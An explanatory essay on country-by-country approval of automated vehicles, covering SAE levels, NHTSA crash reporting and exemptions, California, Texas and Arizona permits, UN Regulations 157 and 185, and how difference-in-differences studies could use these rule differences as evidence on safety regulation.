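# Country-by-country approval of self-driving vehicles as evidence on safety regulation

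## Driving automation, oversight and natural experiments

In automated vehicles, software does some or all of the driving. Governments have allowed them onto public roads at different times and on different terms. Some require an authority to examine and approve a design before anyone may sell or use it. Others let companies start when they judge themselves ready, and rely on crash reports, investigations and recalls to catch problems. The general question for regulation is what the records from these different places can show about when to check safety.

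The phrase "the same kind of machine" needs some care, because people use "self-driving" for two products that differ in who is responsible for driving.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation using six levels defined by SAE, an international engineering society, in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A human drives at Levels 0 to 2, with varying amounts of help, and the system drives at Levels 3 to 5. Most of the examples below come from SAE's chart explaining the levels (2022).

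| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning |
| 1 | The human, with help in steering or in speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human, who must supervise constantly | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | The system, until it requests that the human take over | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
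| 4 | The system, within set limits | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | A car that can drive itself on any road |

Regulators use "driver assistance" for Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the human stays responsible. On a motorway, such a system can keep the car in the middle of its lane and at a distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving. The usual example is a taxi that carries passengers around part of a city with nobody at the wheel. It works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places for which its makers designed it. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, explains that with driver assistance "you are driving", even with your feet off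 the pedals, while with automated driving "you are not driving", even in the driver's seat.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so one car can run at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. The level depends on the feature's design, not on what the human does, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

The main reason not to pool crash data from driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis is that a driver-assistance crash reflects both the human and the machine. Alert drivers can prevent crashes that poor software would otherwise cause, and inattentive drivers can crash even with good software. A driverless taxi crash is much more direct evidence about the automated system, so an average over both kinds of crash would not describe either one.

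The reporting rules also differ. Since 2021 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company must report a driver-assistance crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving, companies must also report crashes that end with a tow-away and many that only damage property. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that it would receive reports of about 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, against 3,704 reports for driver assistance. The higher figure does not by itself show that automated driving is more dangerous, because 2,615 of the 5,425 are less serious crashes of a type that makers of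 driver assistance never have to report. The numbers of vehicles also differ, since millions of cars have Level 2 features and automated fleets are still small.

Companies differ in how much they know about their own crashes. Operators of automated fleets usually have detailed sensor logs, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash late or not at all. NHTSA warns that a company with good remote data may report more crashes than a rival because it knows about more of them.

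Calculating a crash rate also requires exposure, the distance driven. The federal order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the mileage has to come from other sources. In 2026 IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports. NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and noted that it can still obtain mileage in a follow-up investigation.

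### Checks before sale and checks afterwards

Pre-market oversight consists of the checks a regulator must complete before a company may sell or use a product. Post-market oversight covers monitoring, incident reports, investigations, recalls and liability once the product is in use.

Ordinary cars are regulated in two well-known ways. Under type approval, which the European Union and Japan use, a public authority must certify that a vehicle design meets the rules before the vehicle can be sold. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for vehicle safety, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies, and the regulator may test it later. In November 1971, a builder of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote to NHTSA, the American regulator, and mentioned the agency's "approval" of a lamp position. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment, and that conformance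 is the manufacturer's responsibility.

Neither system relies on a single method, however. Deka and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* that under EU law, the authority that granted an approval must keep verifying that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type. In the United States, manufacturers certify the safety of a new car themselves, including its brakes, but they may not sell it until the Environmental Protection Agency has issued a certificate for its exhaust emissions.

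Rules for driving automation mix the two even more. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), under which authorities approve driver assistance systems, has a chapter on monitoring them in operation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show beforehand that the system poses no unreasonable risk, then monitor and report its performance on the road. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group described the texts as relying more on the company's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that follows these negotiations. The part of the package that governs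 approvals is not yet in force. According to a United Nations depositary notice (2026), the draft arrived on 28 July, and there is a six-month period in which it can still be blocked.

The United States is not a pure example of post-market oversight either, because states add their own conditions. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Driving at one stage supplies evidence for the next, so the same miles come after one approval and before another.

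The comparison is therefore one of degree, both in how much a company must prove before first use and in how much the regulator can find out and correct afterwards. If a country with demanding approval also collects better crash data and orders recalls faster, we cannot tell which of these produced a good safety record there.

A general AI system is a model or agent that can be used for many tasks, unlike a system built only for driving. One example is a large language model that drafts text and writes software. Regulators of general AI, like regulators of self-driving vehicles, have to decide how much evidence to require before release and how much to leave to later monitoring. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the EU's AI Act provides for both pre-release evidence and later monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk.

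### Natural experiments and the difference-in-differences estimate

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to approval regimes, but they can look for a natural experiment, a difference in treatment that they did not arrange but can use to estimate an effect. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 while England had no such policy. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after the change. Some methodologists reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases where treatment was assigned almost as if at random, but Craig and colleagues treat such cases as one end of a spectrum. Vehicle approvals are some way from that end, because legislatures and agencies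 choose the dates deliberately.

The standard calculation is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular method of this type. Take the change in the place that approved and subtract the change in the place that did not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose place A approves driverless taxis at the end of one year and place B does not. The numbers in this example are invented and cover all traffic, not only the taxis.

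| Invented data | Injury crashes | Million miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A, year before | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Place A, year after | 880 | 1,100 | 0.80 |
| Place B, year before | 600 | 500 | 1.20 |
| Place B, year after | 575 | 500 | 1.15 |

The crash rate fell by 0.10 per million miles in A and by 0.05 in B. The estimate is −0.10 − (−0.05) = −0.05 crashes per million miles, or 55 fewer crashes over A's 1,100 million miles than if A's rate had fallen by the same amount as B's.

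Simpler comparisons of the same data are misleading. A was already safer than B before it approved anything, so comparing only their second-year figures (0.80 against 1.15) would overstate the effect of approval. Looking only at A would attribute its whole fall of 0.10 to approval, although B had half that fall without approving anything. Raw counts give the wrong sign because people in A drove more in the second year. Crashes fell by 20 in A and by 25 in B, which would suggest that approval added five.

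If the taxis drove 10 million of A's 1,100 million miles, ordinary cars would have had eight or nine injury crashes over that distance at the rate A would otherwise have had (0.85 per million miles). Even a perfect fleet could prevent only those eight or nine, unless it changed how everyone else drives, so most of the reduction of 55 crashes must have another cause. While automated vehicles are a small share of traffic, crash totals for a whole place reveal little about their safety, and researchers need data on the vehicles' own crashes and miles.

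That changes the study design, since the vehicles have no crash record in a place before it admits them. Their crash rates can be compared before and after a rule change only where they were already running. The effect of admitting the vehicles is also separate from the effect of checking them earlier, and only the second bears directly on when to check.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation is simple, but its meaning depends on a claim about something nobody can observe: what would have happened in A without approval. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state the central assumption, parallel trends, as an equation. Write Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) for the crash rates a place would have in the first and second period without approval, and E for an average:

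E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | approved] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | did not approve]

This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the approval. They need not start at the same level, so a place with safer roads can serve as a comparison for one with worse roads. But if A also lowered its speed limits in the year it approved the taxis, the estimate mixes the two effects. Researchers usually check whether the groups' trends were parallel before the approval. Roth and colleagues caution that this check often lacks the statistical power to detect a divergence that matters.

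The date of approval must also be unrelated to the safety that officials expected. This is a stricter condition than parallel trends. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) explains that trends can be parallel even where timing is not random, though the researcher then has to justify that claim. Texas, for example, adopted a permit requirement in 2025, and Ahsan and colleagues link the change to growing deployment and emerging safety concerns. When a bad spell prompts a rule, crash rates may well fall back towards normal afterwards anyway, and the fall can be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Companies can also change their behaviour before a rule takes effect, which distorts the "before" figure. Even a sound estimate describes the effect in places that chose to act, and places that held back may differ.

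The method assumes that what happens in A does not affect B, which is probably the hardest condition for this technology to meet. A company may run the same software in both places, and if a review in A exposes a fault, the company can send the correction to every vehicle it operates. B then gets much of the benefit of A's review without doing its own, so the difference in outcomes between them shrinks and the review looks less useful than it was. The law can also cause spillover. Deka and Sarkar explain that under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

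Both places must also measure the same thing in the same way throughout. Even within the United States, the federal crash-reporting order has not been consistent. In June 2025, NHTSA changed the reporting criteria and introduced a property damage threshold for less severe automated-driving crashes. A drop in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new criteria rather than fewer crashes. Countries can differ even more in which crashes must be reported and how authorities learn about them.

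When places approve self-driving vehicles on different dates, the traditional difference-in-differences regression can use early approvers as the comparison for late ones. If effects differ between places or grow over time, the resulting estimate can have the wrong sign. Newer estimators avoid those comparisons. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers to test how much this matters in practice. The old and new estimates had opposite signs in 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of comparisons, depending on the new method, but they both had opposite signs and differed by a statistically significant amount in only 2.8 to 3.9 per cent.

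The small number of places is likely to be the bigger problem for vehicle approvals. The usual margins of error assume many places both with and without the policy being studied, and Roth and colleagues note that they can be unreliable when few places have it. Of the ten US jurisdictions that Ahsan and colleagues reviewed, four require a permit, two rely on self-certification with reporting duties, and two apply little beyond ordinary vehicle law. Michigan and Wyoming do not fit neatly into any group. With groups this small, one company's bad year in one city could determine the result.

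## United States: federal self-certification and state permits

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment that does the driver's job, so it falls under both. A company that wants to run driverless taxis deals with NHTSA about the car and with a state about permission to use it. The federal rules are the same nationwide, so comparisons within the country are mostly comparisons of state rules.

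### Certifying a vehicle

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, numbered rules about particular parts of a vehicle. For example, No. 111 covers rear visibility and No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles. Under self-certification, the manufacturer checks its own design against every applicable standard, and NHTSA can later demand the evidence behind the certificate.

The federal check that follows self-certification can take years. In July 2022 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, announced that it had certified its car, which has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, as meeting all federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry and reported several apparent violations in December 2024, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In August 2025 the agency exempted the cars for demonstration use, on condition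 that Zoox withdraw every statement that they complied.

No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. A company can install its own system in a car with ordinary controls and certify the car without first giving NHTSA evidence of how the system handles a junction or a child in the road. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments. The law firm Covington notes that the agency does not approve or comment on these documents, and that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

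NHTSA has started work on standards for how automated vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for them. The consortium's work will run until about 2029 if it takes the full three years. In the national strategy it published on 3 September 2026, the Transportation Department also promises the first federal standards for "automated vehicle competency", according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. A federal standard must set an objective test, which is much harder to write for judgement in traffic than for a brake.

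### Recalls and crash reports

Once a vehicle is on the road, NHTSA's powers are much broader. Federal law treats an automated driving system as "motor vehicle equipment", so a software fault can be a safety defect, just as a cracked axle can. A manufacturer that identifies a defect posing an unreasonable risk must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is often a software update to cars the company itself operates.

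NHTSA can also open an investigation before the company acts. This usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency collects complaints and asks the company for records. It may go on to an engineering analysis and then ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order one, but it may have to prove the defect in court, even though nobody had to show a federal regulator that the software was safe before it was sold.

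Much of NHTSA's information comes from the Standing General Order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the manufacturers and operators that the agency has listed and served with it. They must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, even if the system handed control back just before the impact.

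The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five calendar days, and minor crashes involving automated driving by the 15th of the following month. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

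NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to withhold the system version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These are among the details an outsider would most want when judging whether the software was at fault.

The current version of the order dates from 24 April 2025 and took effect on 16 June, as NHTSA explains on its data page. It relaxed several duties:

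| Duty | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of the most serious crashes | Within one day | Within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only trigger is a tow-away | Report required | No report |
| Minor automated-driving crash | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or in certain other cases, such as a crash involving no other vehicle |

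The order lasts for three years from the date of issue, so it will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Exemptions for cars without a steering wheel

The older safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without mirrors or pedals violates several of them no matter how well it drives. Under federal law, NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from particular standards for two or three years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm guide, explains that the applicant must qualify on one of four legal grounds and that the agency must find the exemption in the public interest.

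NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on Zoox's exemption application until 10 April and granted the exemption on 30 July. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, lamps, rear visibility and brakes, and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July 2028. NHTSA's stated legal ground is that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

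The exemption is from equipment rules, but many of its conditions concern driving. Baker Donelson lists the main ones. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not run in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and disclose major software releases. It must also be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent risk. The agency will set the permitted operations through a series of authorisations, which can widen as the technology matures. Staged permission of this kind, which expands as evidence accumulates, is unusual at the federal level.

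Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, criticized the grant, saying "there really was no data behind the promises", according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The staged conditions partly address this complaint by limiting what Zoox can do while NHTSA collects data, but they don't address the objection that the data should have come first.

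Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the market leader, needs no such exemption for its current fleet. Zoox needed one because its vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals, according to TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. If two robotaxis ran identical software, only the one without conventional controls would need federal permission. The strictest federal check before deployment therefore depends on which controls are in the cabin and has little to do with how difficult or dangerous the driving is.

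That check may soon cover fewer vehicles. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the Transportation Department proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The proposal was still pending when Zoox received its exemption. NHTSA has also proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting, windscreens and tyre placards, and plans more for mirrors and lighting. It expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once these changes are finished. But exemptions also let NHTSA impose conditions like Zoox's. Unless the planned driving standards are ready by then, future cars without pedals could reach the road with fewer federal conditions than Zoox's cars have now.

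### Congress

Congress had still not agreed on a national framework for automated vehicles in early December 2026. The broadest proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards, allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree.

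They had not agreed by May, when the full Energy and Commerce Committee passed a wider vehicle bill by 48 votes to 1. That bill contains no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Legislation on automated trucks advanced further, with the House Transportation Committee voting 62 to 2 for a transport funding bill that would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard for them. Each manufacturer would have to present a safety case showing that its truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one.

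The truck provisions depend on a long-term funding law that Congress has postponed. On 1 September the House cleared a stopgap that extends the existing programmes only to 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Overriding state law would also remove much of the variation that makes American states worth comparing for research.

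### California's permits

California has the most demanding system of the states described here. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for its two testing permits and its deployment permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for deployment. Heavy trucks, which California had previously excluded, must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

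The company must also submit a safety case. Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must address, and expects the DMV to examine its substance, with outside technical help if needed. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company must describe how its evidence supports the argument but need not hand over all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The rules do not prescribe a single engineering standard because the department found that no overarching one exists. For deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define that phrase, so much depends on the judgement of the officials who read the application.

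After approval, the company needs a modified permit to make any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. This can require more test miles and an updated safety case. A robotaxi company also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, before it can sell rides. The DMV's new rules did not change that requirement.

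The same package strengthened oversight after deployment. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. The system-failure reports replace California's "disengagement" reports, which counted every time a test car left automated mode, even as a precaution. The DMV concluded that those counts gave little insight into safety. The change is sensible, but it breaks a data series that researchers might have used to compare the years before and after the new rules.

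The DMV can now also restrict a company's operations by fleet size, location, speed or weather without suspending the whole permit. It did so on 11 November 2026, barring Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents around roadworks and traffic control, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The episode is evidence about California's powers after approval, but very little evidence about whether the new entry checks work, because Waymo got its first permits years earlier, before the new mileage and safety-case requirements existed.

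### Arizona, Texas and the District of Columbia

Arizona requires companies to file paperwork, but it does not require test miles or an official's judgment that the software is good enough. Under House Bill 2813 (2021), a company must give the authorities a plan for how police should deal with its vehicles. It must also state in writing that the vehicles comply with federal law, can obey traffic law, can stop safely on their own if the system fails, and meet registration and insurance rules.

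A 2017 Texas law, Senate Bill 2205, let companies run driverless vehicles without state authorisation if the vehicles could obey traffic law, met federal standards, and had insurance and a recording device. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required state authorisation for commercial driverless operation since late May 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) presented the law alongside local incidents from spring 2026, including a Waymo car driving into floodwater, but the legislature had passed the law before those incidents.

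The Texas application, much like Arizona's, relies mainly on the company's own written statements. The larger change is that the state can now suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public. A study that codes state rules only as "permit" or "no permit" would group Texas with California, although only California requires a set number of test miles and a safety case.

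The District of Columbia, whose council makes local traffic law, still blocks driverless service. A bill to allow deployment failed in committee in November 2026 amid arguments over job losses and public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026). These two concerns are hard to separate, so the delay is less suitable for a natural experiment than one caused only by a dispute about jobs.

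The table gives dates for Waymo, so that it follows one company across places. The federal crash-reporting order applies in all of them.

| Place | Required before driverless service | State reporting afterwards | Waymo's paid driverless service began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Written statement of compliance and a police interaction plan | Ordinary crash reports | October 2020, Phoenix area |
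| California | Two test phases of 50,000 miles each, a safety case, a DMV deployment permit and separate authority to sell rides | Collisions, mileage, system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles, plus replies to police notices | August 2023, San Francisco (under earlier rules) |
| Texas, until May 2026 | No state authorisation; vehicle must meet basic legal conditions | Ordinary crash reports | March 2025, Austin |
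| Texas, since May 2026 | State authorisation based mainly on written statements, and a plan for first responders | Ordinary crash reports; the state can suspend or restrict operation | Already running |
| District of Columbia | No route to deployment | Not applicable | Not begun |

Paid driverless rides did not always start earlier in states with looser rules. Arizona came first, but Waymo was charging for driverless rides in California 19 months before it did so in Texas, which required no permission at the time. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, had begun charging in San Francisco even earlier, in June 2022. Companies also choose cities for their engineers, customers and weather, so a start date alone is a poor measure of how much a rule delayed them.

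A state's decisions also have effects outside its borders. After California's freeway ban, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had been driving on them: two in California, plus Phoenix, Austin and Miami. A comparison of freeway crashes in California and Arizona after November 2026 would miss any effect of the ban, because Waymo's taxis would be off the freeways in both states.

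## United Nations, European Union and China: approval before use

Most large car markets outside the United States use type approval, which means an authority must certify a vehicle model before it can be used. For automated driving, one authority assesses the vehicle and its software, and another, often a city or regional government, decides where the vehicle may run. Many of the vehicle requirements come from the United Nations, while national governments control their own traffic.

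### Two treaties on vehicle rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, works under two treaties with different members and different legal effects.

Under the 1958 Agreement, governments write UN Regulations and approve vehicles against them. A country that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other countries grant under it. If the German authority approves a lane-keeping system under UN Regulation 157, Britain cannot insist on testing that system again. British traffic law still determines whether the person in the driving seat may look away from the road.

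Members have six months to object to a new regulation, and silence counts as consent. According to the United Nations notice on the latest one, it fails only if more than one-fifth of members object. Otherwise it enters into force for every member except those that have registered their disagreement or their intention not to apply it yet.

The resulting dates are a poor guide to when automated driving began. United Nations treaty records list Regulation 157 as applying from 22 January 2021 in Thailand, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, but almost nobody in those countries could buy or legally use an automated driving system that day.

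Mutual recognition also concentrates the checking in one authority. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the powers that a draft regulation gave to approval authorities would extend to those that only receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A single authority's staff and judgement can therefore determine the quality of the check for a dozen countries, and manufacturers have some choice about which authority to approach. Countries that rely on the same approval are not independent tests of a policy.

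The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations, which set technical requirements but do not provide for certificates or require members to accept each other's. After a vote establishes a regulation, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a member that cannot do so should explain why in writing. Members may also keep stricter rules.

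The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement. It has no federal safety approvals to exchange, and joining the 1958 Agreement would mean accepting a foreign authority's certificate in place of the manufacturer's own certification to American standards. A country can join without issuing approvals, as Australia has, but Australia accepts approvals from elsewhere. China also belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, even though its government approves vehicles before sale, so staying out of mutual recognition is a separate choice from relying on self-certification.

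American regulators can still borrow from a global text. In comments to NHTSA, MEMA (2026), the US suppliers' association, pointed to a 2024 rule that took performance concepts from Global Technical Regulation 20, on electric vehicles, and kept self-certification. The new UN text on automated driving will be harder to borrow from, because it relies heavily on an assessor's judgement and US standards must set objective tests. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States will almost certainly not write it into federal regulations. For now, NHTSA is pursuing new voluntary guidance instead, and began collecting comments on it on 31 July 2026. The guidance may cover many of the same ideas as the UN text, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management and remote assistance among the possible chapters.

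### From Regulation 157 to Regulation 185

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. It applies to motorways and similar roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop on its own. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the function to traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

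A task this narrow can have an exact test. When another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed, the original text requires the system to avoid a collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where TTC is the time until the cars would collide if neither changed speed, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The first term on the right comes from braking at 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. Losing a speed difference v at that rate takes a gap of v²/12 metres, which the car would close in v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes bite. With a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the system must still try to reduce the impact, but a collision does not by itself mean failure. The rule also sets conditions on how long the other car's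 sideways movement must have been visible.

No formula of this kind covers driving in a whole city. A driverless taxi has to deal with double-parked vans, police officers waving traffic through a red light and children who might run into the road, and nobody can list every combination in advance. The UN forum started a programme on automated driving in 2015. In 2019 it adopted a framework that split the work between what an automated vehicle must be able to do and how to test it, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle-security products. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted a pair of texts that combined the two parts.

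| Text | What it covers | Legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads | Approval in one country counts in others that apply it | In force since 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems generally, with or without a human ready to take over | Approval in one country counts in others that apply it | Due in force about 30 January 2027 unless enough members object |
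| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Largely the same requirements as Regulation 185 | Each member decides how to put it into national law | Established by the June vote; no direct effect on manufacturers |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no vehicle can hold a valid approval under it and there is no safety record to examine. Its six-month objection period started with the UN notice of 30 July, which makes the estimate UN News reported at the time of the vote, that the rules should enter into force in about a month, too early for this regulation. The suppliers' association CLEPA gave a more realistic range of late 2026 or early 2027 in *Shaping the standard* (2026).

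The new regulation applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, much as NHTSA is trying to do with its own standards.

### What a manufacturer must show

The assessment under the new UN texts begins with the company, which must run a safety management system. This is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may approve a design change, and investigating what goes wrong on the road. The procedures must cover the product from early development until after deployment. Authorities audit them, and the January 2026 draft that Sidley describes also calls for periodic independent audits inside and outside the company. An audit can establish that engineers follow a sensible process, but the system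 they build may still misjudge cyclists.

The evidence about the product itself goes into the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its taxi will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The argument could be that the taxi slows beside parked vehicles to a speed from which it can stop within the distance it can see. The company would then need evidence that the sensors detect a partly hidden person, that the software slows the taxi, and that the brakes stop it in time on a wet road. It must also describe the operating conditions in which the claim holds.

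Three kinds of testing supply most of this evidence.

- In simulation, engineers can run the parked-van case thousands of times with different speeds, gaps and lighting. The results are worthless if the simulated sensors see better than the real ones, so the company must show that its simulation tools are credible and document their limits.
- On a test track, they can repeat a dangerous situation with a dummy in place of the pedestrian and compare the car's behaviour with the simulation.
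- On public roads, the system meets traffic that nobody scripted, although serious hazards are rare and may never appear during the trial.

The authority can question the test environment, ask for a demonstration or require further tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each vehicle must also store data on safety-relevant events. CLEPA accepts the principle but warns that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

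A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average safety of ordinary traffic, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is also hard to measure, because no country keeps a separate crash rate for careful drivers. The draft contains plain-language requirements, such as one that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical safety threshold. Approval therefore depends heavily on how the authority interprets the safety case.

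Governments are still working out how to do that. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. In October, members held the first of a series of workshops to compare interpretations. The guidance document that accompanies the texts gives examples but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, creates no new obligations. If two authorities would judge the same safety case differently, mutual recognition lets the more lenient decision count in every country that applies the regulation. This is a bigger problem for self-driving vehicles than for headlamps, because two laboratories can measure the same headlamp beam.

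Some newer systems use an "end-to-end" design, in which a single AI model handles the whole task, from sensor data to driving decisions. Japan has asked for a review of whether such systems need their own requirements, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI development, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would speed up corrections, but safety assurance would rely more on checks of the organisation that trains the model and less on checks of the model itself.

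### Approval in the European Union

Regulation 2018/858 is the EU's general law for approving cars, vans, lorries and buses. An approval from one member state is valid throughout the Union. The European Commission (2025) explains that the law brings UN regulations into this system as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping. Driver assistance is approved separately, under UN Regulation 171 or through an exemption for new technology.

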